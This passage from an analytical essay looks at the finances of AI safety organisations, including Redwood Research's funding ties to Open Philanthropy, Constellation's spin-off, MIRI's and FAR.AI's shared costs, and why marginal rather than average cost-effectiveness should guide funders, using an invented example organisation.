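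The critics also argued that the closeness gave Redwood less reason to publish. An organization normally has to write up its results so that funders can judge them, but Redwood's main funder already knew its plans and could ask about them informally. If the critics were right, everyone else had less evidence about Redwood's research than its funder did. This matters for an organization that also trains people, because applicants also need to judge its research.

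Redwood's leaders replied at length, mainly about growth and management rather than these relationships. They called expanding too quickly Redwood's most important mistake, and said that Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy, had warned against this several times. Close contact had evidently given the funder a good understanding of the problem. Redwood expanded anyway, and Open Philanthropy gave it another $10 million in 2022. A more distant funder might have known less but been more willing to make the money conditional on slower growth.

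Redwood also objected to treating all $20 million as the cost of its research, since about a third was for Constellation. The critics had written that Redwood had 3.5 times the funding of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, but had not produced 3.5 times as much. Without Constellation's third, the ratio falls to about 2.3. Redwood's research may still have been poor value, but including Constellation's funding made it look like worse value than it was.

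Some of the formal ties have since ended. Karnofsky left the board in November 2023 and Cotra in August 2024.

### Shared costs and the next dollar

Combining activities can save money because a second programme can use the same office, accountants and payroll system as the first. MIRI earned $244,000 in 2025 by sharing its office, enough to cover about half of its rent. According to Cause IQ's *Constellation Research Center*, Constellation earned $1.06 million from its programmes in 2023, equal to 38% of its spending. FAR.AI's office can't have covered more than 38% of its costs in 2024, even if it brought in all of FAR.AI's earned income.

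The savings make it harder to tell which activities are worth the money. In the invented organization below, each activity's benefit is the number of extra years of good safety research it leads to.

| Activity | Cost | Research years | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house research | $3.0 million | 60 | 20 |
| Fellowship | $0.5 million | 10 | 20 |
| Online course | $0.5 million | 2 | 4 |
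| Rent and administration | $1.0 million | none directly | none directly |
| Whole organization | $5.0 million | 72 | 14.4 |

Suppose that, if the fellowship were independent, it would need another $300,000 for premises and administration. It would then produce 12.5 research years per million dollars instead of 20. The saving is a good reason to run it inside the organization, even if the fellows never learn anything from the in-house researchers.

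Suppose a funder can get 10 research years per million dollars elsewhere. The organization's average of 14.4 is higher than that, but its online course produces only 4. If the organization closed the course and the funder spent the $500,000 elsewhere, the field would gain five research years and lose two.

The average is an even worse guide to what a new gift would do. The organization may struggle to hire more researchers, and its mentors may have no time for more fellows, but an online course can nearly always take more students. Another $500,000 might therefore go to the course and produce at most two more research years. The average would fall only to 13.5, and a funder who looked only at the average would conclude that the gift had succeeded.

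Differences between programmes within real organizations may be much larger. CAIS estimated that its conference social was about 1,500 times as cost-effective as ML Safety Scholars, so an average of the two would be nearly useless. CAIS was right to estimate each programme separately, although its estimates were shaky.

Accounts rarely help show how an organization divides its money, partly because there is no single correct way to divide shared costs. MIRI records nearly all of its rent under management, whereas FAR.AI records nearly all of its rent under programmes, which is reasonable because one of FAR.AI's programmes is an office. Management was 26% of MIRI's spending in 2025 and 13% of FAR.AI's in 2024. MIRI's figure would have been 20% if it had charged its rent to its programmes, so part of the difference comes from bookkeeping.

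A funder can learn more by asking what an organization would save if it stopped a programme, and what it would do with another $500,000. Stopping a programme usually saves less than the programme's share of total costs, because the rent stays the same.

### Stopping one activity and keeping the other

CAIS said it ended ML Safety Scholars because it expected a shorter course to be better value, and MIRI said it ended its agent foundations research because its leaders doubted the work would produce results in time. Redwood gave no clear public reason for ending its training programmes or for Constellation's independence. None of these changes is known to have seriously damaged the organizations' remaining work, but the organizations made the changes themselves or at least took part in them. A funder who stops paying for either research or outreach can leave the other with unexpected bills.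 MIRI paid $483,000 for its premises in 2025, more than a quarter of what it spent on research, and still owed about $710,000 on its lease at the end of the year. If donors stopped paying for its outreach, the research team would need a smaller office, new tenants or more money.

Because FTX collapsed, Redwood never received the $6.6 million that the FTX Future Fund had promised it, which was more than half of what Redwood spent in 2022. Redwood still took in $12 million that year, almost all in contributions, and went ahead with REMIX that winter. Either the other funding made up for enough of the loss, or Redwood's leaders were slow to cut back. Because nearly all the money was unrestricted, outsiders can't tell which activity the loss affected.

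Constellation's departure was more orderly. According to Cause IQ, Redwood transferred $4.34 million to the new organization, including a grant already restricted to Constellation. That restriction made it easier to decide which money should leave with the office. The transfer probably counts as spending in Redwood's accounts and as income in Constellation's, so adding the two budgets for 2023 would count it twice.

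Redwood then shrank by much more than the loss of an office would explain. If Constellation accounted for a third of the $12.8 million that Redwood spent in 2022, about $8.5 million went to everything else. In 2024 Redwood spent $2.9 million. The critics had described layoffs and departures before the separation. Redwood's return for 2023 lists five members of its technical staff, four of whom left that year, two by the end of June. Redwood had also changed its research agenda and stopped running bootcamps. Because so much changed at once, the accounts can't show how the separation affected the research.
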